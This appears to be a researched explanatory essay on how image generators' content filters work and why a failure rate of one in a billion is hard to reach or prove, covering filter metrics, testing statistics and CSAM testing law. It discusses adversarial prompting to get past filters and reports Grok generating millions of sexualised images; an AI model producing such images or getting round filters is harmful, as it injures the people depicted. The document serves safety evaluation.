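# Content filters on image generators: why a one-in-a-billion failure rate is hard to guarantee, and what adversarial prompting changes

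## How does an image service block harmful pictures, and what counts as a failure?

An image generator is an AI model that makes a picture from a written request or alters a picture that a user uploads. Most people use one through a service such as ChatGPT, which surrounds the generator with a series of automatic checks, usually called content filters, that try to stop pictures that break the company's rules. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported 4 billion pictures a week across ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. That is about 6,600 pictures a second, far too many for people to inspect, so software makes nearly all the decisions.

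Filtering software blocks some harmless pictures and lets some harmful ones through. A failure is a picture that breaks a stated rule and reaches the user. A forbidden picture that a filter withholds is not a failure. Neither is the wrongful refusal of a harmless request, although that is still a drawback.

### One request, from the typed words to the account

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a chain for a release shortly before Images 2.6. (A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model.) Suppose a user uploads a photograph and types an instruction for changing it.

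The service first has a language model compare the text of a request with OpenAI's policy, and refuses the request before it reaches the generator if the model finds a violation. This check can't assess the picture, which doesn't exist yet. An alarming request may be for a medical diagram or a film poster, and an innocent one can still produce a picture nobody wanted.

A second system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all text and images before they reach the generator. It assesses an uploaded photograph together with the instruction, because the instruction can ask for a harmful edit to a harmless photograph. If it finds a violation, generation doesn't start.

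The service also checks uploads for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated material where the law defines it that way. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes two tools for this. Hash matching converts a picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of abuse pictures that investigators have already catalogued. It works even if someone has resized or compressed the file, but it finds only catalogued pictures, so it misses newly generated ones. To detect new pictures, a service needs a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a picture is to belong to a given category.

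If the request passes, it reaches the generator, whose training is another safeguard. OpenAI trains its models not to produce harmful pictures, so the generator may draw something milder than the user asked for. The effect can be large. In OpenAI's tests for its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which used prompts written to draw out forbidden pictures, 22.0% of the pictures made in the ordinary mode broke the rules. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws and has learned to turn a harmful request into a safe one, 6.7% did. This training affects how many bad pictures the filters have to catch, but it is not a filter layer itself, because nothing inspects the request or the picture and makes a separate decision.

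The safety reasoning model then checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and the service withholds the picture if it breaks the policy. This is the only check on the picture itself.

Review of accounts comes later and is slower. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card describes human review of past conversations and account suspensions only for biological misuse. In a separate 2025 description of its child-safety measures, OpenAI wrote that human experts review possible abuse after a classifier flags it, and that its child safety team bans the account and reports every instance, including mere requests, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that collects such reports. In November 2026 the company added a graduated response for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection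 Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the user sees a warning and loses access for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

Account review can stop a user from making more attempts by banning them, but it cannot take back a picture that somebody already has. It also depends on knowing who the user is, and through the API, the person typing is another company's customer. In its guide *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI therefore asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each user and recommends limiting how fast one user can send requests. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some people it has banned come back under new accounts.

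### Scoring a filter

Imagine that the last filter in a chain examines 1,000 finished pictures, of which 20 are truly harmful. The numbers are invented.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless pictures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The filter's recall is the share of harmful pictures that it catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Its miss rate is the share of them that it lets through, here 2 of 20, or 10%, so the two rates always sum to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures that it blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all pictures, before filtering, that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

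The base rate depends on the service's users, and it matters as much as anything about the filter. Only 18 of the 67 blocked pictures were harmful, so nearly three in four blocks affected an innocent user, even though the filter correctly allows 95% of harmless pictures. If the base rate fell tenfold, to 2 harmful pictures in 1,000, the service would look about ten times safer with the same filter, because the harmful share of delivered pictures would fall from roughly 0.2% to 0.02%.

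Making a filter stricter usually raises recall but also produces more false positives. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) shows both effects in a test built on the work of outside testers. When OpenAI added the chat model's own refusals to its filters, the share of results that kept to the rules rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the share of acceptable requests that the system did not refuse fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. A better classifier can reduce false positives while keeping recall about the same. OpenAI estimated that the CSAM classifier it released in November 2026 would flag 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive pictures, as Newsroom America reported.

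Recall is also an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, pointed out such a difference in the published results for that same classifier. Its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse pictures tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The miss rate for Black children was therefore more than twice as high as for any other reported group, which a single recall figure for the whole test set would have hidden.

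Calculating all of these numbers requires knowing which 20 pictures were harmful. In a test, a judge, either a person or a model, decides whether a picture counts as a failure. For thousands of pictures, the judge is normally another model. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used an automated grader and took the consensus of ten judgements on each picture. This reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, and in the later card OpenAI cautioned that its automated labels may contain errors. If the filter and the judge both mistake a harmful picture for a safe one, the picture reaches the user and the test doesn't count it as a failure.

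### Four failure rates for one service

Measuring the failure rate of a whole service, rather than one filter, also requires choosing what to divide the failures by. Suppose a service delivers 10 billion pictures in a year and receives 10 million harmful requests. Most of those requests come from people who ask once, bluntly, and give up. But 100,000 are deliberate attempts, in which somebody rewords or repeats requests to find one that the filters miss (adversarial prompting). Over the year, 10,000 harmful pictures get through, half of them in response to deliberate attempts. For simplicity, assume that each request asks for one picture and that harmless requests never produce harmful pictures.

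This service fails once per million pictures delivered, once per thousand harmful requests, and once per twenty deliberate attempts. The last figure is the attack success rate, since 5,000 of the 100,000 deliberate attempts succeed. In total, the service fails 10,000 times a year, or about 27 times a day. The company could truthfully advertise that 99.9999% of its pictures keep to the rules, even though a determined user needs about twenty tries to get one that breaks them.

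The four figures measure different things, and the first, the rate per picture delivered, is the easiest to make look good. If the number of people making birthday cards and slide decks doubled, that rate would halve even though the number of harmful pictures stayed the same. Of the four, the yearly count tracks the number of people harmed. The attack success rate matters to anyone worried about a particular attacker with a particular target.

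Social media companies have long used a measure close to the first, called prevalence, which is the number of violations divided by all the content on the platform. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a paper about the European Union's law on online platforms, gives the example of Facebook reporting hate speech in 2 of every 1,000 posts. Facebook gets such figures by drawing a sample of what people saw and labelling it. Counting complaints would be easier, but, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) points out, users do not always report content they went looking for. This problem is much worse with an image generator, because the first person to see a harmful picture, and often the only one, is the person who asked for it.

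These rates are easy to confuse in published tests. In the Images 2.0 test, the filters missed 27 forbidden pictures, which were 3.9% of the 685 forbidden pictures the generator made and 0.9% of all 3,112 pictures in the test. OpenAI lists the 3.9% beside a figure of 99.1% for safe outputs, which leaves 0.9%, so a reader could take either 3.9% or 0.9% for "the failure rate". Neither is a rate per picture delivered in ordinary use, because OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations, and it warned readers about this. For the main Images 2.5 model, the corresponding share was 1.09% of test prompts. Weekly failures can't be estimated by multiplying that share by 4 billion pictures a week, which would give about 44 million, because the card doesn't report how often users send requests like those in the test.

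### Why the kind of harm matters

A company can publish a rate of 2 in 1,000 for hate speech and then try to lower it, but nobody would accept that rate for CSAM. As Rodriguez and colleagues note, possessing such pictures is a crime in most of the world, and each viewing victimises the children again. Even one picture is a serious harm, so no number of them seems acceptable. Sexual pictures of real people made without their consent raise a similar problem, because they have an identifiable victim who is harmed however rarely the service fails. Both call for a near-zero harm threshold, which requires that a given kind of output never occur, or occur so rarely that nobody expects to see a single case.

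Violence and hate are different because people disagree about where to draw the line. A battlefield scene may be gore or history, and a caricature of a religious figure may be satire or an attack. The failure rate therefore depends partly on who judges the pictures and what rules they apply. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that it had moved from matching pictures against a list of forbidden types towards assessing the real risk of harm. That may well be sensible, but such a change can alter the failure rate even if the pictures stay the same. A target of one failure in a billion makes little sense where reasonable people would disagree about one picture in fifty.

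The strict categories also have difficult borderline cases. Judging an image can require estimating the age of a person who may not exist, and an image doesn't show whether someone consented. Still, the central cases are clear, which is often not true of "hateful" images, and it is at least possible to define what zero failures would mean.

These are also the categories with the least public data. The Images 2.5 results have separate rows for sexual content, hate, gore, extremism and several other subjects, but none specifically for sexual material involving minors. Compromising depictions of real people fall under "other", along with religious satire. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories around minors, but the card doesn't include the results. Part of the reason may be legal. Creating CSAM is a crime in the United States even to test a safeguard, and OpenAI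 has complained that this makes its protections harder to validate. The company was able to train and test its classifier on restricted data from past cases by working with NCMEC. Testing on that data measures how well a filter recognises existing abuse pictures, but not how often a generator would produce new ones.

So the strictest demands fall on the harms that are hardest for developers to test for. A near-zero threshold might be one failure per billion pictures delivered. The questions here are whether any image service can reach that rate and whether anyone could establish that it had. A harder question is how much the rate would mean once someone deliberately looks for failures.

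## How many failures does a rate of one in a billion allow?

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a volume of 4 billion pictures a week. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a billion means about four failures a week, or 208 a year. The number of failures grows as the service does, even if the safeguards stay just as good.

### How many pictures the large services make

On 8 September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion pictures a week. The weekly total grew by up to a third over the next eight weeks. At a constant failure rate of one in a billion, that growth would have raised the expected number of failures from about three a week to four.

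Google publishes running totals instead of weekly figures. Its Nano Banana image models appeared in August 2025 and had made more than 5 billion pictures by 13 October, according to PPC Land's *Nano Banana expands to Search and NotebookLM with 5 billion images created* (2025). By 19 May 2026 the total was more than 50 billion, according to *I/O 2026* by Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026). That is about 45 billion more pictures in 31 weeks, or an average of 1.4 billion a week. The pace by May was probably higher, since people made only about 200 million pictures in the first week.

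The figures for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, are less reliable. In January 2026, Grok's own account on X claimed 5.5 billion images in 30 days, according to Blockchain News' *Grok Imagine Surpasses 5.5 Billion AI Images Generated in 30 Days* (2026). That would be about 1.3 billion a week. xAI also reported 1.245 billion videos in the 30 days before 2 February, according to TechSpot's *xAI launches Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026). Videos complicate the calculation because a ten-second clip contains hundreds of frames, and one bad frame may make the whole clip a failure.

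These totals come from different months, so adding them up is crude, but they suggest roughly 7 billion pictures a week across the three companies. If all three achieved one failure per billion, they would still have about seven failures a week in total.

### From a rate to a count

If a service delivers N pictures with a failure rate of p per picture, the expected number of failures is N × p. (The companies' totals may include some pictures that the filters withheld, but this makes little difference here.) N × p is an average, and the actual count varies around it. If every picture has the same small chance of failing, independently of the others, a service that averages four failures a week will have eight or more in about one week in 20, and none in about one week in 55.

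To get the chance of a clean week, start with one picture, which is fine with probability 1 − p. All N pictures are fine with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

where e is the constant 2.718... The approximation is extremely close when p is tiny. With 4 billion pictures and a rate of one in a billion, Np is 4 and e^(−4) is 0.018, so the chance of a clean week is 1.8%. The table applies the same formula to other rates, for a service that makes 4 billion pictures a week.

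| Failure rate per output | Expected failures per week | Expected failures per year | Chance of a clean week | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 million | 208 million | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 20.8 million | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 | 2.08 million | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 4,000 | 208,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
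| 1 in 10 million | 400 | 20,800 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 40 | 2,080 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4 | 208 | 1.8% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.4 | 21 | 67% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.04 | 2.1 | 96% | 12% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.004 | 0.21 | 99.6% | 81% |

For most of the table, cutting the failure rate p tenfold prevents nine failures in ten but doesn't visibly change the chance of a week with no failures. That chance starts to rise only once p is about as small as 1/N.

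Suppose a near-zero harm threshold means a 95% chance of a year without a failure. Then e^(−Np) must be 0.95, which makes Np about 0.051. With N at 208 billion pictures, p is about 2.5 × 10^(−13), or one in 4 trillion. That is about 4,000 times stricter than one in a billion, and a service that achieved it would fail about once in twenty years at its present size. Even a 50% chance of a year without a failure requires a failure rate of about one in 300 billion.

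Much of the difficulty comes from the number of pictures a service makes. At a failure rate of one in a billion, a small service that makes a million pictures a week would have a 95% chance of going a year without a failure. A large service with the same safeguards and the same kind of users would average 208 failures a year.

### The three shares behind the rate

The rate p depends on the users as well as the safeguards. If each request produces one picture, p is the product of three shares:

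p = (share of requests that seek the harm) × (share of those for which the model makes the picture) × (share of such pictures that the filters miss)

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 seeks a particular kind of forbidden picture. In a week of 4 billion requests, that is 400,000. To keep failures to four, the model and the filters together can let through at most 1 in 100,000 of them. The model's training could prevent 99% of the pictures and the filters catch 99.9% of the rest, or the training could prevent 90% and the filters catch 99.99%. In OpenAI's deliberately provocative test of Images 2.0, the share that got past the model's training multiplied by the share the filters then missed was about 0.9%, nearly 900 times that limit.

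Multiplying the shares only works if each one describes the cases left over from the one before. A trained model may still draw a forbidden picture precisely when a request is hard to recognise as harmful, and a filter may be less reliable on the same request. The filter's recall on obvious examples would then be too high to use in the formula.

OpenAI's method deals with this reasonably well. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card, the detection rate is the share of the model's violating pictures that either the prompt check or the picture check caught. The third share is the remainder, which neither check caught, so it already accounts for both checks and any overlap between them. The first share has to come from a study of real traffic.

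The formula also leaves out harmful pictures that nobody asked for. These would have to be very rare, because nearly all requests are harmless. If the model accidentally produced a harmful picture once in a million harmless requests, and the filters missed one in a thousand of those pictures, accidents alone would account for the entire allowed rate of one in a billion.

A developer can improve the model and the filters but has much less control over what people ask for. The table below shows how the failure rate changes when only the requests change. In every row, the model and filters together let through 1 in 100,000 harmful requests.

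| Week | Pictures | Requests that seek the harm | Expected failures | Failure rate per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 billion | 400,000 | 4 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Harmless use doubles | 8 billion | 400,000 | 4 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Harmful requests rise tenfold | 4 billion | 4 million | 40 | 1 in 100 million |
| Both happen | 8 billion | 4 million | 40 | 1 in 200 million |

If both changes happened in the same year, the company would report a rate five times worse, while the number of failures would have grown tenfold. Holding the 1 in 100,000 fixed is also optimistic, since new users may ask in ways that the model and filters handle less well.

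Sudden changes in what people request from image generators are normal. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations with Google's image models from early 2026, using software that groups conversations by subject without anyone reading the prompts. Of the 831 groups they kept, 375 matched social media trends. This suggests that trends drive a good deal of what people make, though it doesn't give their share of all traffic, because the researchers kept only clear cases in five chosen categories.

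A trend in what users request can also be harmful. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in just a few days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number at just over 3 million, including images of men and children. A failure rate measured the month before would have been a poor predictor of the rate during those days.

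### When failures come in clusters

The formula for a clean week assumes that failures are independent and that the failure rate is constant. Neither assumption is realistic. The expected number of failures is still N × p even if failures are linked and the rate varies, as long as p is the true average rate over the whole period.

People rarely make just one picture. The conversations that Tucker-Ray and colleagues studied contained 5.2 million prompts, about 2.5 per conversation. The researchers tracked, among other things, small changes to the last picture and new attempts with nearly the same prompt. If one picture in such a series is a failure, the next is much more likely to be one too. Users also share prompts. In September 2026 OpenAI let people attach the prompt when they share a picture, so that others can try it with their own photographs. A prompt that leads to a failure can spread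 from person to person with or without this feature.

Suppose failures arrive in bursts of 100, and a burst happens about once in 25 weeks. The average is still four failures a week and 208 a year, so p is still one in a billion. But the chance of a clean week is now 96% instead of 1.8%, the chance of a clean quarter is better than even, and the chance of a clean year is about one in eight. A clean quarter is therefore much weaker evidence of a low rate than the simple formula implies.

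Clustering also changes the failure rate needed for a 95% chance of a year without failures. If failures came in bursts of 100, an average rate of one in 40 billion would be enough, which is a hundred times less strict than without clustering. The looser requirement offers little reassurance, because in a bad year the service's users and victims would face a hundred failures at once.

The rate can also jump when something breaks. A service with 4 billion pictures a week makes about 24 million an hour. If, as before, 1 request in 10,000 seeks the harm and the model makes the picture for one in ten of those, a faulty update that switched off all the filters for an hour would let through about 240 harmful pictures. That is more than the 208 that one in a billion allows for the whole year. To stay at that level, a company needs filters that rarely make mistakes and almost never stop working.

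### Counting failures and measuring harm

Someone could object that p counts every failure equally. A slightly too gory film poster that only one person sees counts the same as a fake nude of a named pupil that goes round her school, so two services can have the same p while one does far more damage. A better measure would weight each failure by its severity and the number of people it reaches, then add up the weights.

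The objection is right about broad averages. If p covers all of a service's rules, the company can lower it by reducing mild, common failures while the severe ones continue. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of harm would be better. If ten kinds of harm each have a rate of one in a billion, and no picture falls under more than one, the total is ten failures per billion pictures, or 40 a week at OpenAI's volume.

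The harm from a failure also depends on how many people see the image. Grok's sexualised images appeared as posts on a social network, where strangers could see them immediately. Someone who gets a harmful image in a private chat can also save it and share it, often without the company ever finding out, so it is hard to account for reach in any published figure.

Weighting changes little for CSAM or for sexual pictures of real people, because almost every failure there is a serious harm. People can still disagree about how much the last few failures matter. A total of 208 images in a year is tiny compared with 1.8 million in a few days, so anyone who wants to reduce total harm would rather deal with the worst services than improve a good one from one failure in a billion to one in 4 trillion. Someone who thinks that no company should ever produce such a picture would still find 208 a year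 unacceptable.

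## How much testing would prove a rate of one in a billion?

A company that claims a failure rate of one in a billion has to check a very large number of pictures to support the claim. Even a test with no failures proves little if it is small. A service that fails on average once in 2,000 pictures will produce 1,000 in a row without a failure about 60% of the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester checks n pictures, chosen at random from ordinary traffic, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). The tester can reject any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The borderline is where

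e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 and p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, at most one such test in twenty would produce no failures. Showing a rate below one in a billion therefore takes about 3 billion trials without a failure, which is a little over five days of OpenAI's traffic.

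Published tests are far smaller. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 used 3,112 pictures, so even no failures would only have shown a rate below about one in 1,000, and only for the deliberately provocative prompts in the test.

If the tester finds one failure, the borderline rate is the rate at which the test would produce at most one failure 5% of the time. That gives e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05, so np is about 4.7. The calculation continues in the table.

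| Failures found | Pictures needed to show a rate below one in a billion | Days of OpenAI's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 billion | 5 |
| 1 | 4.7 billion | 8 |
| 2 | 6.3 billion | 11 |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 18 |
| 10 | 17.0 billion | 30 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 3 billion pictures, finds a failure and then continues to 4.7 billion gets two chances to pass. For a service with a true failure rate of one in a billion, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

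The test can also fail services that meet the target. A service with a true rate just under one in a billion averages almost three failures in 3 billion pictures, so it would fail the zero-failure test about 95% of the time. A service with a true rate of one in 10 billion would pass 74% of the time. To be 95% sure of passing, a service would need a true rate of about one in 60 billion.

### Aircraft and self-driving cars

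The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is fewer than one per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cited a calculation that, at this rate, one critical system would have about a 10% chance of causing even one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That makes the target reasonable for aircraft, but the same rate per picture would mean four failures a week for OpenAI's image service, because the service makes far more pictures than a fleet flies hours.

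Nobody could run enough tests to prove a failure rate that low for flight software. In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before failing, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

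Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion. They accepted that very reliable systems exist, such as American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But they argued that engineers learn of such reliability from long use, after the product is in service. Aviation's software guidance therefore set no numerical failure rate and specified good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this provided far less assurance than the target required.

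Testing self-driving cars poses the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

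Estimating the rate to within 20% takes more testing than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles. By the same formula, estimating an image service's failure rate of one in a billion to within 20% would take about 96 billion pictures, or 24 weeks of OpenAI's traffic.

### From a clean test to a clean week

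The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but people whom a service might harm would probably rather know how likely it is to go another week without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini answered this kind of question with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a belief about the rate and updates it as evidence comes in.

Suppose that before the test, the tester considers every failure rate equally plausible. After n clean pictures, each rate p has a weight proportional to e^(−np), so low rates now count for more than high ones. The chance that the next m pictures are also clean is e^(−mp) for any given rate. Averaging this over the weights gives

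chance of m more clean pictures = n / (n + m)

If m equals n, the chance is one half, so after a clean run of any length, the service has only an even chance of another equally long one.

After 3 billion clean pictures, the chance that the next week's 4 billion are all clean is 3/7, or 43%. The chance of a clean year is 1.4%. This is consistent with the rule of three, which under the same assumptions gives a 95% probability that the rate is below one in a billion, because a rate a little below that still produces a failure in most weeks. To be 95% sure of a clean week, the tester would first need 19 clean weeks, or 76 billion pictures, and to be 95% sure of a clean year, the tester would need 19 clean years.

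An engineer who knows the system well might reasonably consider very high failure rates implausible, and the Bayesian method can start from that more optimistic belief. But the result then depends mostly on that belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, testers who want an even chance of a million hours without failure, but are willing to test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe they have that chance before they start. Someone would have to justify such a belief with other evidence, such as the record of similar systems or statistical methods that estimate rare failures from fewer tests.

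### Judging 3 billion pictures

Image generators avoid the main obstacle in aviation, because each picture is a complete trial and a data centre can make thousands at once. Butler and Finelli considered cases like this. If a system handles one input a month but can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They also pointed out that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

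Telling correct outputs from wrong ones is now the bigger problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and noted that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, which made doubts about the "test oracle", the means of judging each output, more important. For an image service, the oracle is the judge that decides whether each image should have been blocked.

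At ten seconds per picture, checking 3 billion pictures by eye would take one person 8.3 million hours, or about 4,200 working years. A company could in principle hire 4,200 people for a year, but they would be looking through users' private pictures for perhaps three failures, and a tired reviewer could easily miss one. In practice, an automatic judge has to do most of the checking.

Suppose the judge has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be very good. It would still wrongly flag 3 million of the 3 billion pictures, and the few real failures would be mixed in with them. People could check the flagged pictures by hand. At ten seconds each, this would take about four years of full-time work for one person, which a large company can afford.

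Failures that the judge misses are a more serious problem, because nobody looks at the pictures it passes. If its recall is r, each picture has a chance of only p × r of being a failure that the judge catches. A clean test then shows that p × r is below 3/n, so the limit on the failure rate itself becomes

p < 3 / (r × n)

With a recall of 50%, the tester needs 6 billion clean pictures instead of 3 billion.

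Some judges that researchers commonly use do much worse than that. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on image generators, compared automatic judges with human labels on about 1,300 pictures. The table shows the judges' results for nudity in pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that people agreed were violations. The last column applies the formula above.

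| Judge | Precision | Recall | Clean pictures needed to show one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 33% | 95% | 3.2 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed criteria | 68% | 71% | 4.2 billion |
| CLIP-NSFW | 63% | 57% | 5.3 billion |
| NudeNet | 71% | 24% | 12.5 billion |
| Q16-CLIP | 80% | 19% | 15.8 billion |

This set had only 64 pictures, 21 of them violations, so the percentages are rough. Results also varied between generators. NudeNet's recall was 8% on pictures from DALL·E 3 and 5% on pictures from Google's Nano Banana 2. Gemini's recall for nudity was at least 70% on all four services in the main comparison, but its recall for DALL·E 3 pictures about suicide was only 37%. Some capable models were of little use as judges because they refused to assess many pictures. GPT-4.1 refused 242 of the 582 pictures in a separate set.

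The false alarm rate is harder to apply to ordinary traffic. Gemini wrongly flagged about 7 of the 43 GPT-Image-2 pictures that people didn't consider explicit violations, or 16%. At that rate it would raise around 480 million false alarms in 3 billion pictures. The rate should be far lower in ordinary traffic, because the pictures in the study came from attempts to get forbidden content and many were near misses. But even at 0.1%, almost every flag would be wrong, however precise Gemini was in the study.

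A recall figure measured on other pictures also may not apply here, because the formula uses the judge's recall on pictures that have already got past the filters. If a company uses the same model as its filter and its judge, that recall could be close to zero. Measuring it properly requires a collection of failures, and a service that fails once per billion pictures produces very few of them.

Human labels are also uncertain. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity and lower for the other categories, from 0.24 for hate to 0.38 for self-injury. The raters were members of the research team with little written guidance, so trained reviewers with detailed rules might agree more often. But even if reasonable reviewers disagreed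 about only one delivered picture in a million, a sample of 3 billion would contain 3,000 disputed pictures, and the choice of how to label them could change the failure rate a thousandfold.

### A new version restarts the count

Five days of traffic also reflect only what people asked for that week. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a test predicts reliability only if its inputs resemble those in real use, and that the same software can be much less reliable for one group of users than for another. When a new trend goes viral, people may send prompts that the sample didn't cover. The tester could spread the 3 billion pictures over a year by checking about one in every 70, but the service won't stay the same for that long. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026, and Images 2.6 followed about eight weeks later.

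A clean record for one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next, because new training can change what the generator draws and a new filter can miss things the old one caught. Even a repair can introduce failures. If a company retrains a filter to catch pictures like one that got through in a test, the service has probably improved, but the filter may now miss other pictures it used to catch. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to be highly confident in a repair was to run the repaired system for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure.

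Repeated testing and repair also improves reliability more slowly as it goes on. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units over the same period, so nearly 12 times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused trouble. The same is likely to happen with an image service, where testers first find the requests that fail most often.

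A company could argue that its earlier versions all met the target, so the next one probably will too. This is reasonable up to a point. If all n earlier versions succeeded, and the tester knew nothing beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Three successes give 80%, and it takes 18 to reach 95%. The formula assumes that the versions are alike in the ways that matter and that someone confirmed each one met the target.

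Restarting the count for each new version is a minor problem when the target is one in a billion, because OpenAI's service makes enough pictures for a new test every five days. It makes stricter targets impossible to prove this way. For example, a 95% chance of a year without a failure requires a failure rate of about one in 4 trillion. Showing that would take about 12 trillion pictures without a failure, or 58 years at the present volume, and a version will probably last only a few months.

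### When the test pictures are illegal

A tester can't ask the model for CSAM and count how many images it makes, because in the United States creating such images is a crime even in a test.

A company can avoid generating pictures for the test by checking those its users have already made. But this evidence comes too late for the first victims, and the company needs a judge with a known recall. François, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026) that nobody could say how well child-safety detection systems worked. Some classifiers learn from confirmed abuse pictures. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimate, and can miss pictures in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. Customers often can't find out which kind they are buying.

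OpenAI's November 2026 classifier is an exception because the company published its results, including the lower recall for Black children. Those figures may well not hold for pictures that slip past an image service's filters, since the test used existing abuse material. If they did hold, a tester who counted only pictures of Black children as failures would need about 4.9 billion clean pictures to show a rate of one in a billion. The same test for each of the other groups would need 3.3 to 3.5 billion.

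François and colleagues proposed that trusted organisations such as NCMEC keep a secure collection of verified material and test developers' classifiers on it, without the developers seeing the pictures. This would give much better estimates of recall.

Testing the generator itself requires a change in the law. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers" check, before release, whether a model can produce CSAM, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The government wrote in a memorandum on the change that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or confirm that an improvement works. The Home Office minister's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) describes a testing defence that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

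The proposal let ministers make regulations that create a legal defence for people they authorise to test. It did not give developers immediate permission, and a developer without authorisation still risks prosecution. The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026. One of its sections, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating such images. In August 2026 the official text still labelled that section "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

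Legal testing would help developers find serious weaknesses before release, but it couldn't establish a rate of one in a billion. If authorised testers made a million pictures without a failure, they would have shown a rate below three in a million for the prompts they chose. If the model did fail, the testers would have created the kind of abuse pictures they were trying to prevent, and somebody might have to look at them.

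Researchers at MIT, working with the child safety nonprofit Thorn, found a way to check what an image model has been specialised to produce without generating any images. Their method examines LoRA adaptors, small add-ons that people train to specialise an existing model, for instance in watercolours or in child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers feed random data into the model, record how it transforms the data at several points inside, and stop before it produces a picture. They then average these responses and compare them with those from adaptors whose purpose they already know. According to a press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (2026), the method identified the adaptors specialised for CSAM with 100% accuracy in tests on variants of three types of model.

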